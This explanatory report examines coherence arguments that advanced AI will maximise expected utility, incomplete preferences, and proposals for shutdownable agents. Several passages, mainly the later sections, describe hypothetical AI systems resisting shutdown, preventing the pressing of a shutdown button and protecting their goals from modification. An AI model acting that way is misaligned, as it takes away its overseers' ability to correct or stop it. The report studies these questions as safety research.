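1. An agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
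3. So advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

Predictions about power-seeking and shutdown need the further premise that AI systems will have utility functions they can satisfy better if they have more resources and run for longer.

### From no cycles to a full ranking

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has proved the first premise and that it is false. He traces the mistake to Omohundro, who overlooked completeness. Omohundro equated an absence of cycles with transitivity, and then assumed that any transitive relation ranks all the options.

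Preferences can be acyclic without being transitive, and transitive without being negatively transitive. Suppose a driver in the San Francisco area prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, but has a preferential gap between Berkeley and Palo Alto. Her preferences contain no cycle, but they are not transitive. Now suppose that, like Nora, she prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto and has a gap between Berkeley and each of the other two. Her preferences are now transitive, but they do not rank the three cities. A ranking requires negative transitivity, so she would also have to prefer San Francisco to Berkeley or Berkeley to Palo Alto.

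Omohundro's example gives her no reason to have either preference. The driver who went in circles wanted to make each leg of the trip, including the one back to where he started. She wants to make only one trip, from Palo Alto to San Francisco. The argument therefore assumes negative transitivity when it assigns a utility to each city.

The driver could fill the gaps in her preferences by ranking Berkeley at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. But any of these rankings would add to her preferences, and the argument doesn't require her to add one or to choose the same one every time.

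Thornley finds a second gap, which is that Omohundro's treatment of risky choices ignores continuity. Omohundro presented that part of his proof as a simpler version of a proof by the economist Green, who had assumed continuity and all the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except independence.

### What each theorem assumes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness as an axiom and does not mention sure losses. Two other theorems have the same structure, but they don't take the agent's probabilities as given.

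Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. For example, if someone would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize, she considers rain more likely. In Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's theorem, the agent ranks propositions, including ones about its own acts, by how much it would like them to be true.

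Theorems like these show that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a probability function and a utility function can represent them. This suits the aim of normative decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as a minimal account of rationality. The theorems do not show what will happen to an agent whose preferences violate those conditions.

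Richard Cox's theorem is about belief. If an agent's degrees of belief are numbers and meet certain conditions, one can rescale them to obey the laws of probability. Dutch book theorems are also about belief, but unlike Cox's theorem, they involve sure losses.

| Theorem | Subject | Does it assume completeness? | Does it mention dominated strategies or sure losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | Preferences between acts | Yes | No |
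| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences between propositions | Yes | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief | Not for preferences, but every degree of belief is a single number | No |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief | Not for preferences, but every degree of belief sets an exact betting price | Yes |
| Complete class | Policies for acting on what one observes | Yes | Yes |

The complete class theorem is the most promising of these because it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. Suppose a farmer has to choose a plan before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. The numbers are the values she places on each harvest.

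| Plan | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4 | 1 |
| Wheat | 1 | 4 |
| Some of each | 3 | 3 |
| Last year's crop | 2 | 2 |

Growing some of each dominates last year's crop because it is better in both kinds of summer, so no probability of rain could make last year's crop the best choice. Rice is best if the chance of a wet summer is more than two thirds, wheat is best if it is less than one third, and some of each is best in between. Wald's theorem generalises this pattern. As Thornley states it, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the states.

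But each cell of the table contains a single number, so the farmer can already compare any two harvests. If the results were holidays in Cork and Ayr, Nora could not fill in the table, because her two ways of valuing them rank them differently. The proof treats each plan as a point with one coordinate for each state, and finds a line that separates the plans the farmer can carry out from any that would dominate her choice. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. These points can be defined only if each result has a single number. The theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences, so it cannot show that Nora must have them.

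### Can anyone supply the missing theorem?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Thornley with a small coherence theorem of his own. The theorem assumes that an agent has a price for every switch from one situation to another, with a negative price meaning that someone would have to pay the agent to switch. It also assumes that no series of switches can bring the agent back to where it started with less money. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y, and from y to z, someone would have to pay it to go from z to x.

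Shah's theorem rules out some cycles, but not preferential gaps. An agent with gaps can meet the requirement that every switch have a price, although Shah thought completeness was implicit in it. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would need at least $3,000 to swap either one for the other, so a trader who took her from one to the other and back would have to pay her at least $6,000. If she had a preference or were indifferent, she would make at least one of the swaps for free.

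Shah also objected that English summaries of theorems rarely include every assumption, so it is unfair to accuse people of error for leaving one out. Thornley replied that it doesn't matter which results we call coherence theorems, because the argument's first premise is false either way. Thornley's position is stronger. Leaving out an assumption is harmless if everyone agrees that the agents satisfy it, but the dispute here is over whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.

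Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing step. He argued that if an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, because the agent has no preference that would make it refuse. The trader could swap Nora's Cork holiday plus voucher (Cork+) for Ayr, swap Ayr for Cork without the voucher, and then charge her to get the voucher back. If so, avoiding such losses would require complete preferences, and the complete class theorem would cover the rest of the argument.

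This reply has the same weakness as Chang's two-offer pump. Here too, Nora has no preference that would make her agree, and under Thornley's policy she would refuse to exchange Ayr for Cork.

Yudkowsky objected that one can also say the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies without being coherent. He thought it mattered whether an agent's strategy is dominated, not whether a theorem can represent its preferences. Thornley pointed out that one can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, so it is not an example of incomplete preferences. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and a worse version of A.

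Nora's preferences among Ayr, Cork+ and Cork fit this description, and no utility function can represent them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes a similar point about a single menu. An agent that picks B over A+ today may pick A+ from the same menu tomorrow, so we can't infer from today's choice that it prefers B.

However, Yudkowsky's emphasis on dominated strategies supports a stronger reply. Suppose Nora knows that a fair coin will decide whether she chooses between Cork+ and Ayr or between Cork and Ayr. As before, Cork scores 500 on her first utility function and 200 on her second, and Ayr scores 200 and 500. Cork+ includes the voucher, which adds 20 to each of Cork's scores, so it scores 520 and 220.

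| Plan | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Ayr from the first menu, Cork from the second | 350 | 350 |
| Cork+ from the first menu, Ayr from the second | 360 | 360 |

The second plan is better on both functions, so Nora should not adopt the first, although each choice in it is permissible on its own. If the columns of the farmer's table stood for two utility functions instead of two kinds of summer, the same reasoning would show that every undominated plan is best for some weighting of the functions. This holds in general if the agent can randomise between plans. So if a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, and the agent chooses an undominated plan for everything it might face, its plan will match what some expected-utility maximiser would do.

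This result comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted but falls short of his conclusion. It assumes transitivity, independence and continuity rather than deriving them from the avoidance of losses. It also doesn't determine which weighting the agent will use, or require the agent to use the same one in situations it hadn't planned for.

Other defenders of the coherence argument claim that it is reasonable to expect any capable system to have complete preferences, whatever the theorems prove. In their view, an agent with a single gap in its preferences behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser, and the agents worth worrying about will be close to maximisers. Some add that remembering refused options takes up memory that an agent could use for something else. Thornley replies that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently from a maximiser. But he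 grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may end up with something close to a maximiser. That would be a result of how people build AI systems rather than of the need to avoid sure losses.

### Will advanced AI avoid every sure loss?

The philosopher Adam Bales published a separate criticism of the argument in 2023 that does not rely on completeness. He suspects that there is a good argument for completeness, because he treats preferences as dispositions to choose. On that definition, however, Nora's gap counts as a failure of transitivity rather than completeness.

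Bales starts with continuity, which an agent violates if it will always pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, however small the chance of it. This may seem foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, which is something it wants. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues against such preferences, but the argument does not involve a guaranteed loss. Bales adds that a well-designed AI might have preferences of this kind. If it counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, it would pay a fixed price to make that outcome even slightly less likely.

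He also doubts the premise that advanced AI will avoid all sure losses. Developers, market competition and AI systems that help to build their successors will all push towards greater competence, but being open to a money pump does no harm unless someone runs the pump. To do so, a trader would have to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. Anyone able to do that could often exploit the agent in another way, such as by lying to it, which consistent preferences would not prevent.

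Making an agent fully consistent also has costs:

- Developers could have spent the same effort on other abilities, such as better judgement about financial markets.
- Maximising expected utility across a very detailed set of possibilities requires more computation than any realistic system could perform.
- An AI with cyclic preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it might build a system that prefers A to C. That system would pay to replace C with A, which the original AI regards as a change for the worse.

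Bales points to organisations that survive fierce competition without consistent preferences. Company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences (the Condorcet paradox). The comparison is only suggestive, because boards also vote to give each member a say, and a single AI system need not have that purpose. He also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more chances to be inconsistent.

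His objections are compatible with a weaker conclusion, that competitive pressure may push AI systems to behave more like expected-utility maximisers in the situations they meet most often, especially where people could exploit them. Omohundro expected more, because he thought a self-improving system would also look for weaknesses in situations that had never arisen. Bales's point about costs gives such a system a reason to leave some of those weaknesses unfixed.

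### Would an inconsistent agent want to change?

Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), describes a "coherence force" that pushes agents towards consistency. For an agent to change itself as a result, she says, something like the following has to be true:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if this depends on how all its preferences fit together.
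- It faces a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority.
- It treats the possible loss as a reason to become consistent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

Grace examined the third condition in a separate essay. Yudkowsky had imagined someone with cyclic preferences about pizza toppings, who pays a penny over a series of swaps and ends up with the same slice as before. To an outside observer, this person has wasted a penny. Grace asks why the person should trust their dislike of losing a penny over their liking for the swaps, each of which looked good or fair to them.

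Grace extends the puzzle to an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By trading back and forth, it can move between any two amounts of money without making a trade it minds. Its preferences then seem to imply that everything is worth the same, in which case becoming less consistent is as good as becoming more consistent. Grace observes that people do not reason this way and seem to grow more consistent over time, but she wants an explanation that would also apply to an AI unlike us.

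Part of the answer is that the pizza eater can compare whole plans. If they keep their slice, they end up with the same pizza as if they went round the cycle, plus a penny they would rather have. This gives them a reason not to complete the cycle, but not yet a reason to change their taste in toppings, since they could also decide in advance to refuse one of the swaps. Another possible answer relies on selection instead of the agent's own reasons. An agent that is content to waste resources will have fewer of them, and therefore less influence than its competitors.

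### Utility functions without goals

Even if every advanced AI maximised expected utility, we would know little about what it would do. Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to every other history. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not exclude such functions, because its outcomes can be whole histories as well as states of the world.

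The same method can defend an agent whose preferences seem cyclic. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. If the agent values a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, it violates no axiom. As with Maurice's holidays, the axioms constrain behaviour only if we limit what counts as a different outcome.

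Shah concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, and that an argument for AI risk has to show separately that AI systems will pursue goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but they do not come from coherence theorems. Omohundro's prediction that a chess program will resist shutdown depends on its utility function rewarding future wins. A program whose utility function rewards only histories in which it lets people switch it off would also maximise expected utility, but it would not resist. Omohundro himself accepted that explicit goals could override the drives.

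AI Impacts replies in part that an agent that becomes more consistent will probably end up with goals close to those it began with. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to perform some exact series of movements. It will also stop working against itself, unlike a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses the last one's policies. So if an AI already has ordinary goals, greater consistency should make it pursue them more effectively. Grace says it is unclear how strong this pressure is, and it may often be too weak to matter.

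This reply assumes that the AI already has something like ordinary goals. Its example also allows another solution. In this report's terms, the agent has a preferential gap between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. The agent can avoid waste without settling on twelve, by never buying red balls for more blue balls than it sells them for.

Bales suggests looking for evidence about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. A function that gives one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when or where, would favour surviving and acquiring resources, as Omohundro predicted. Researchers could study current training methods to see whether they tend to produce goals this broad, or ask whether capable systems are likely to have simple utility functions.

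## Would an agent with preferential gaps have reason to remove them?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid sure losses if it looks ahead and remembers what it has refused. It might still do better with complete preferences, and if it could foresee that, it would have a reason to remove its gaps. The best argument that agents have such a reason applies to those that decide how to trade before they know what they will have to trade. Even then, such an agent can get the same benefit by adopting a plan, without changing its preferences. But it may have no reason to keep its gaps either, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give AI agents gaps on purpose, as *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes.

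### A committee whose members can each say no

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth at first defended incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), he imagines a committee that has ordered a pizza and will change the order only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of whether the pizza has the other topping. They will exchange a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But one member will veto a change from pepperoni to mushroom, and the other will veto the reverse.

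Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every change it accepts makes each member at least as well off as before, so no series of changes can leave the committee with its original pizza and less money. Wentworth concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

His four pizzas do not quite establish the second part, because a utility function can match all the committee's preferences: 0 for plain cheese, 1 for each single topping and 2 for both toppings together. But suppose that both members would like a little extra cheese. They would then exchange pepperoni for pepperoni with extra cheese, but one of them would still veto exchanging mushroom for either. No utility function can represent these preferences. They have the same pattern as those of Nora, who prefers Cork with a dinner voucher to Cork without it but has a gap between Ayr and each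 of them.

Wentworth also points out that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles. Each member has a ranking of the options, and the committee prefers one option to another when every member ranks it higher. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is finite if there are finitely many options. The members play the same role as the utility functions in the sets that represent Nora's preferences, so they can be parts of a single agent, which Wentworth calls subagents. He suspects that humans behave more like a committee than like a single maximiser.

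His other example is a financial market. Traders make exchanges that benefit both sides, and what the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. That distribution depends on earlier trades, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer. Yet markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit.

### A contract between the members

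Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the objection that traders can sign contracts about future exchanges as well as exchange goods. These contracts can fill the gaps in the market's preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a pizza that the two of them, John and David, have to share.

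| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David will receive a few offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

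John and David sign a contract before the offers begin. John agrees not to veto anchovy when they have mushroom, and David agrees not to veto pepperoni when they have anchovy. The pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no preferential gaps.

A smaller version shows what the contract achieves. Suppose there are only three pizzas (mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni). John and David are equally likely to start with each, and they get a single offer, which is equally likely to be for any of the three. There are then nine equally likely combinations of starting pizza and offer. With the vetoes, they trade in only one of them, when they have mushroom and are offered pepperoni. With the contract, they also trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

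| Final pizza | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, while a ninth of the total probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

The two new exchanges balance here because they are equally likely. Suppose instead that half the offers are for pepperoni and a quarter are for each of the others. The contract would then turn anchovy into pepperoni in 2/12 of cases but mushroom into anchovy in only 1/12, and David would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John and David toss a coin when they sign the contract to decide whether David gives up his veto. The overall chance of anchovy is then 4/12, as it was with the vetoes, while the chance of mushroom falls from 2/12 to 1/12 and that of pepperoni rises from 6/12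 to 7/12.

### Strong incompleteness is a failure of negative transitivity

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They claim that a contract can improve on any strongly incomplete preferences, and that a utility function can represent any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. If both claims are true, an agent that takes every such improvement will end up with a utility function.

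When strict preference is transitive, strong incompleteness is the same thing as a violation of negative transitivity:

1. Suppose that the agent's preferences are strongly incomplete. Then B ≻ A, but neither B ≻ C nor C ≻ A, which violates negative transitivity.
2. Now suppose that they violate negative transitivity, so that B ≻ A but neither B ≻ C nor C ≻ A. If C ≻ B, then transitivity would imply C ≻ A. If A ≻ C, it would imply B ≻ C. So the agent has no preference in either direction between C and A, or between C and B.

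The second claim is therefore the standard theorem that asymmetric and negatively transitive preferences over a finite set have a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell prove it by sorting the options into the tiers that negative transitivity creates, with no preferences within a tier, and then ranking the tiers. The resulting utilities only rank the options. To show that the agent maximises expected utility, they would also need independence and continuity. When a reader asked about independence, Wentworth answered that he had not looked into it much.

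Only the first claim is new. Wentworth and Lorell argue that preferential gaps lead an agent to miss an improvement in its overall chances, whereas money-pump arguments are meant to show that gaps lead to a loss.

### Who gains from the contract?

In the version with three pizzas, the contract changes the result in only two of the nine cases.

| Starting pizza | Offer | Change for David | Change for John |
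|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | +2 | −1 |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | −1 | +2 |

Each of them has a one-in-nine chance of gaining two units and a one-in-nine chance of losing one, so each gains a ninth of a unit on average. But in both cases the pizza they get is worse for one of them, and they can agree to the contract only because neither knows yet who that will be.

The timing of the contract therefore matters. If John and David already have the mushroom pizza, John would refuse to sign, because the contract would lower his expected utility from 2⅓ to 2. They might exchange mushroom for anchovy, and they have no anchovy pizza for David to give up in return.

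Two people can also fail to agree on a contract that would benefit them both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, though bets between them might then help. Readers added that contracts can be expensive to negotiate, and that people with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. One reader imagined John and David as castaways waiting for a boat with room for only one of them. Neither would let the other board in return for a later favour, because nobody can reverse a death. Wentworth accepted that the argument may fail when a necessary exchange has no chance of happening.

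A single agent doesn't have to bargain with anyone, but it is less clear that the agent gains from the contract. Its two utility functions are two ways of valuing the same pizza, and in both cases where the contract changes the result, the agent has a preferential gap between the old pizza and the new one. Nora faces the same problem with the sweetened ticket, which gives her better overall chances than the plain one but never a prize she prefers to the one the plain ticket would have given her.

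Whether the agent should want the contract therefore depends on which side is right in the dispute about such tickets. Stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend, implies that the agent should prefer having the contract, because it makes a better pizza more likely and changes nothing else. The rival principle, statewise maximality, allows the agent to lack a preference. An agent that compares expected values on several utility functions must agree with stochastic dominance here, because the contract raises the expected value from 19/9 to 20/9 on both functions in this example.

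But such an agent does not need new preferences to get this benefit. Before it knows which pizza it will have, it can plan to exchange mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni. It can carry out this plan and still have a gap between anchovy and each of the others, and it can adopt a different plan the next time.

### Far-sighted designers and short-sighted agents

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any option that one of the agent's utility functions ranks below what it already has. Under this rule, Nora refuses Ayr even though she could then have exchanged it for Cork with a free dinner. An agent that follows Thornley's Caprice Rule compares whole series of trades instead. If it knows it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will not end up with mushroom, so it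 does not need a contract.

A short-sighted agent would keep the mushroom pizza without knowing that it had missed anything. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that he didn't know would win. A loss that the agent doesn't know about gives it no reason to fill its preferential gaps, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without filling them.

A far-sighted designer might still choose the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that their example combines foresight and short-sightedness, because John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They considered this realistic, since evolution, a human designer or stochastic gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) might shape an agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that training might make complete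 preferences hard to avoid. But the coherence argument was supposed to show that a capable agent would complete its preferences by itself to avoid losses, and if this is left to designers, they can choose to keep the preferences incomplete.

Thornley adds that a designer might have reason to commit a short-sighted agent to certain trades even if its preferences were complete. Suppose that many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. An agent that prefers sausage to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom should then trade its pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, which it can exchange for sausage. It would never make the first trade if it considered each trade by itself. The commitment makes up for the agent's lack of foresight, and its benefit doesn't depend on preferential gaps.

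He also argues that filling a gap does not always help a short-sighted agent. Suppose that a designer expects Nora to face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5:

- She can settle on Cork, or take Ayr and later have the chance to exchange it for Cork with a voucher.
- She can settle on Ayr, or take Cork and later have the chance to exchange it for Ayr with a voucher.

She misses a better version of her holiday if she settles on Cork in the first situation or on Ayr in the second. If she chooses Cork with probability p in both, the chance that she misses out is

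0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer could make Nora prefer Cork, so that p is 1, or Ayr, so that p is 0, but the chance of the loss would still be 0.5. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, a preference for Ayr would reduce that chance to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make Nora look ahead, and she could then avoid the loss without the new preference.

This calculation assumes that Nora is equally likely to choose Cork in both situations, which is not true of an agent that keeps whatever it has. Suppose she has already booked Cork in the first situation and Ayr in the second, and gives up a booking only for one she prefers. She then misses out in both. If the designer makes her rank Ayr above Cork but below Cork with the voucher, she gets the voucher in the first situation and keeps Ayr in the second. Her chance of missing out falls from 1 to 0.5, and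 she is never worse off. So it does matter here whether the agent keeps what it has or chooses at random, although Thornley writes that it doesn't. For agents that settle their gaps at random, his calculation answers the argument. For short-sighted agents that behave like Wentworth's committee, filling a gap can be an improvement.

### When the agent does not know which offers will come

Wentworth's main answer to Thornley was that looking ahead isn't enough, because an agent may think carefully about the future and still not know which offers it will get. For example, when someone offers to trade John and David an anchovy pizza for their mushroom one, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

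Thornley replied that the agent can treat exchanging mushroom for anchovy as a lottery. Suppose an offer of pepperoni will follow with probability 0.5, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Taking anchovy then gives the agent pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. If the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, it makes the exchange. If it has a preferential gap between the two, it may make the exchange or keep mushroom.

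The utilities from the pizza example show when each of these happens. Let q be the chance of ending up with pepperoni after taking anchovy. The exchange is then worth 3 − q on David's function and 1 + 2q on John's, while mushroom is worth 1 on David's and 2 on John's. The exchange is always better on David's function, and it is better on John's when q is more than one half. The Caprice Rule therefore requires the exchange when q is at least one half and permits either choice when q is lower. An agent that refuses when q is low does not knowingly give up something better, just as in the case where Nora's second offer depended on a coin.

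The agent might get something better than mushroom by taking anchovy, and can't get anything worse, but that doesn't mean it should take anchovy however small the chance of pepperoni. That rule treats the gap between anchovy and mushroom as a tie, and an agent that applies it to several gambles ends up with cyclic preferences.

Wentworth also suspected that Thornley's examples work only because they are small. In a short series of offers, most trades have no chance of happening, so filling a gap makes no difference to the result. He observed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. He expected this to matter less with many more trades available.

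The number of offers does not by itself determine whether an agent has reason to remove its preferential gaps. The theorems about Dynamic Strong Maximality in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cover series of any finite length, as long as the agent can assign probabilities to what might happen. A real agent can't work through every possible series, but Wentworth and Lorell accept that an agent with complete preferences also has to think about future offers. For example, how much it should want a mushroom pizza depends on how many vegetarians are likely to come by and how much time is left. They suggest that the contract may therefore have to specify a policy that changes as the agent learns more, instead of a fixed ranking.

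### Do gaps close as the agent makes choices?

An agent that has no reason to remove its preferential gaps all at once might still lose them gradually. One reader objected that the Caprice Rule slowly completes an agent's preferences, because the agent gains a new preference each time it chooses between two options it doesn't rank. Thornley conceded that this could happen, but thought the agent would first have to choose from a wide enough range of options. Depending on the details, that might take a very long time or never happen.

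Sami Petersen calls this process trammelling. Suppose that Nora chooses Ayr over Cork, and the travel agent then unexpectedly offers her Cork for a €5 fee. She has a preferential gap between Ayr and Cork with the fee. But if she never settles for anything worse than an option she has turned down, she must keep Ayr, because she has already turned down Cork without the fee. After enough choices like this, she might act as though she had a complete ranking.

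Petersen argues that this is not a problem if Nora knew about both offers from the start. Dynamic Strong Maximality then ruled out only the plan of taking Ayr and paying to change back, and left her free to end up with either holiday. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it had been free to go either way. The same reasoning applies if Nora assigned probabilities to the offers. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

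The theorems concern agents that had not considered some of the offers at all. They assume that preferences are transitive and that chance plays no part.

- If the surprise adds new choices but no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. The agent remains free to choose between any outcomes that it was free to choose between before.
- If the surprise adds new outcomes, as the fee does in Nora's case, some choices can become fixed, but there is a limit to how many.

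To find the limit, Petersen sorts all outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. For Nora, one class might contain every version of the trip to Cork and another every version of the trip to Ayr. The best outcome in each class can never be worse than something she has turned down, because nothing is better than it. So however many choices she has made, she remains free to choose between the best version of Cork and the best version of Ayr. With ten classes, she would always be free to choose among at least ten outcomes.

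This guarantee is narrow. If there are a hundred versions of each holiday, it protects Nora's freedom to choose between the best version of each, but she may rarely be offered those. It also requires that if she can compare x with y, and y with z, then she can compare x with z. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album violates this condition, because she can compare the egg with the egg plus $3,000, and the egg plus $3,000 with the album, but not the egg with the album. Her outcomes therefore can't be divided into separate classes, and the theorem does not apply to her. It applies only if no improvement to an outcome, however large, makes it comparable with an outcome in another class.

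Wentworth is concerned instead with whether the agent's behaviour will continue to show gaps. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) distinguishes the preferences that go into an agent's decision rule from its revealed preferences, which an observer could infer from its behaviour. Petersen shows that the rule leaves several options permissible, but Wentworth was unsure whether Petersen's proposal ensured that the revealed preferences would keep their gaps. Wentworth also uses "trammelling" more broadly, to include an agent that commits itself in advance to something like the pizza contract.

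In response to Wentworth, Thornley agreed that an agent that sticks to its plans will act in a money pump as though its preferences were complete. He thought it an open question whether this behaviour would come with the other usual signs of a preference. For example, after turning down free Cork, Nora might always keep Ayr rather than switch to Cork with a fee. Yet if she had turned nothing down, she might refuse to pay even a small amount to get Ayr instead of Cork with a fee. An observer could test whether she still has the gap by giving her a new, unconnected series of choices. If she again chooses sometimes one holiday and sometimes the other, the gap is still there.

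### Would the agent mind losing its gaps?

Omohundro expected advanced agents to protect their goals. For example, an agent that prefers x to y has a reason to refuse an offer to reverse that preference, because after the reversal it would choose y when it could have had x. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized his argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

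This reason for refusing seems to disappear when the agent has a gap. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make Nora prefer Cork to Ayr. If she agrees, she will choose Cork whenever she has to choose between them. Her present preferences give her no objection to that choice, because she doesn't prefer Ayr. Thornley acknowledged this problem in his exchange with Wentworth and Lorell and had not found a solution. Nora would not necessarily look for a hypnotist, since she has no preference for losing the gap either. But if someone else wanted to remove it, or if the change happened by accident, she might have no reason to resist.

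Tim L. Williamson has argued that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling a gap leads the agent to choose between other options in ways that look bad from its current perspective. Thornley had read only a short version of the argument and was not convinced by it.

A change of this kind could go wrong for the woman with the egg. She has a gap between the egg and $3,400, and another between the album and $3,400, but she prefers a coin toss between the two prizes to the cash. Suppose the hypnotist offers to fill both gaps in favour of the cash. Each change seems harmless by itself, but if she accepted both and still satisfied independence, she would prefer the cash to the coin toss. That would reverse a preference she has now, so she has a reason to refuse.

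However, she has no such reason to refuse every way of filling her gaps. The hypnotist could make her choose by a weighted average of her two utility functions. If both functions rank two options the same way, the average does too, so it would preserve all her existing preferences. Her current preferences therefore give her a reason to avoid careless changes to her gaps, but not a reason to keep them.

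Agents with and without preferential gaps may differ less in their reasons to keep their preferences than the usual argument implies. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing effective means to one's goals, does not require an agent to preserve those goals. If they are right, an agent needs some other reason to keep its preferences, whether or not it has gaps.

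*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) argues that preferential gaps are maintainable because agents with them can avoid dominated strategies. This removes one reason for an agent to fill its gaps, but it does not give the agent a reason to protect them. Thornley has also considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, which would give them that reason, though he would not want to rely on it.

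## Can incomplete preferences make an AI agent willing to be shut down?

An agent with complete preferences will usually care whether people shut it down, and will try to influence whether they do. Thornley proposes to prevent this by giving the agent a preferential gap between earlier and later shutdown. Together with several further conditions, the gap implies that the agent never sacrifices anything to change its chances of shutdown. Small experiments have produced part of this behaviour. But such an agent also ignores some risks that its users would want it to avoid.

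### Why complete preferences cause trouble

People can't rely on shutting down an agent that has both the means and the motive to stop them. *The Shutdown Problem* concentrates on the motive, because the means include web browsing, text channels and robot limbs, which also make an agent useful. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
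- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can leave their shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, including transitivity, backward induction, and that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it itself.

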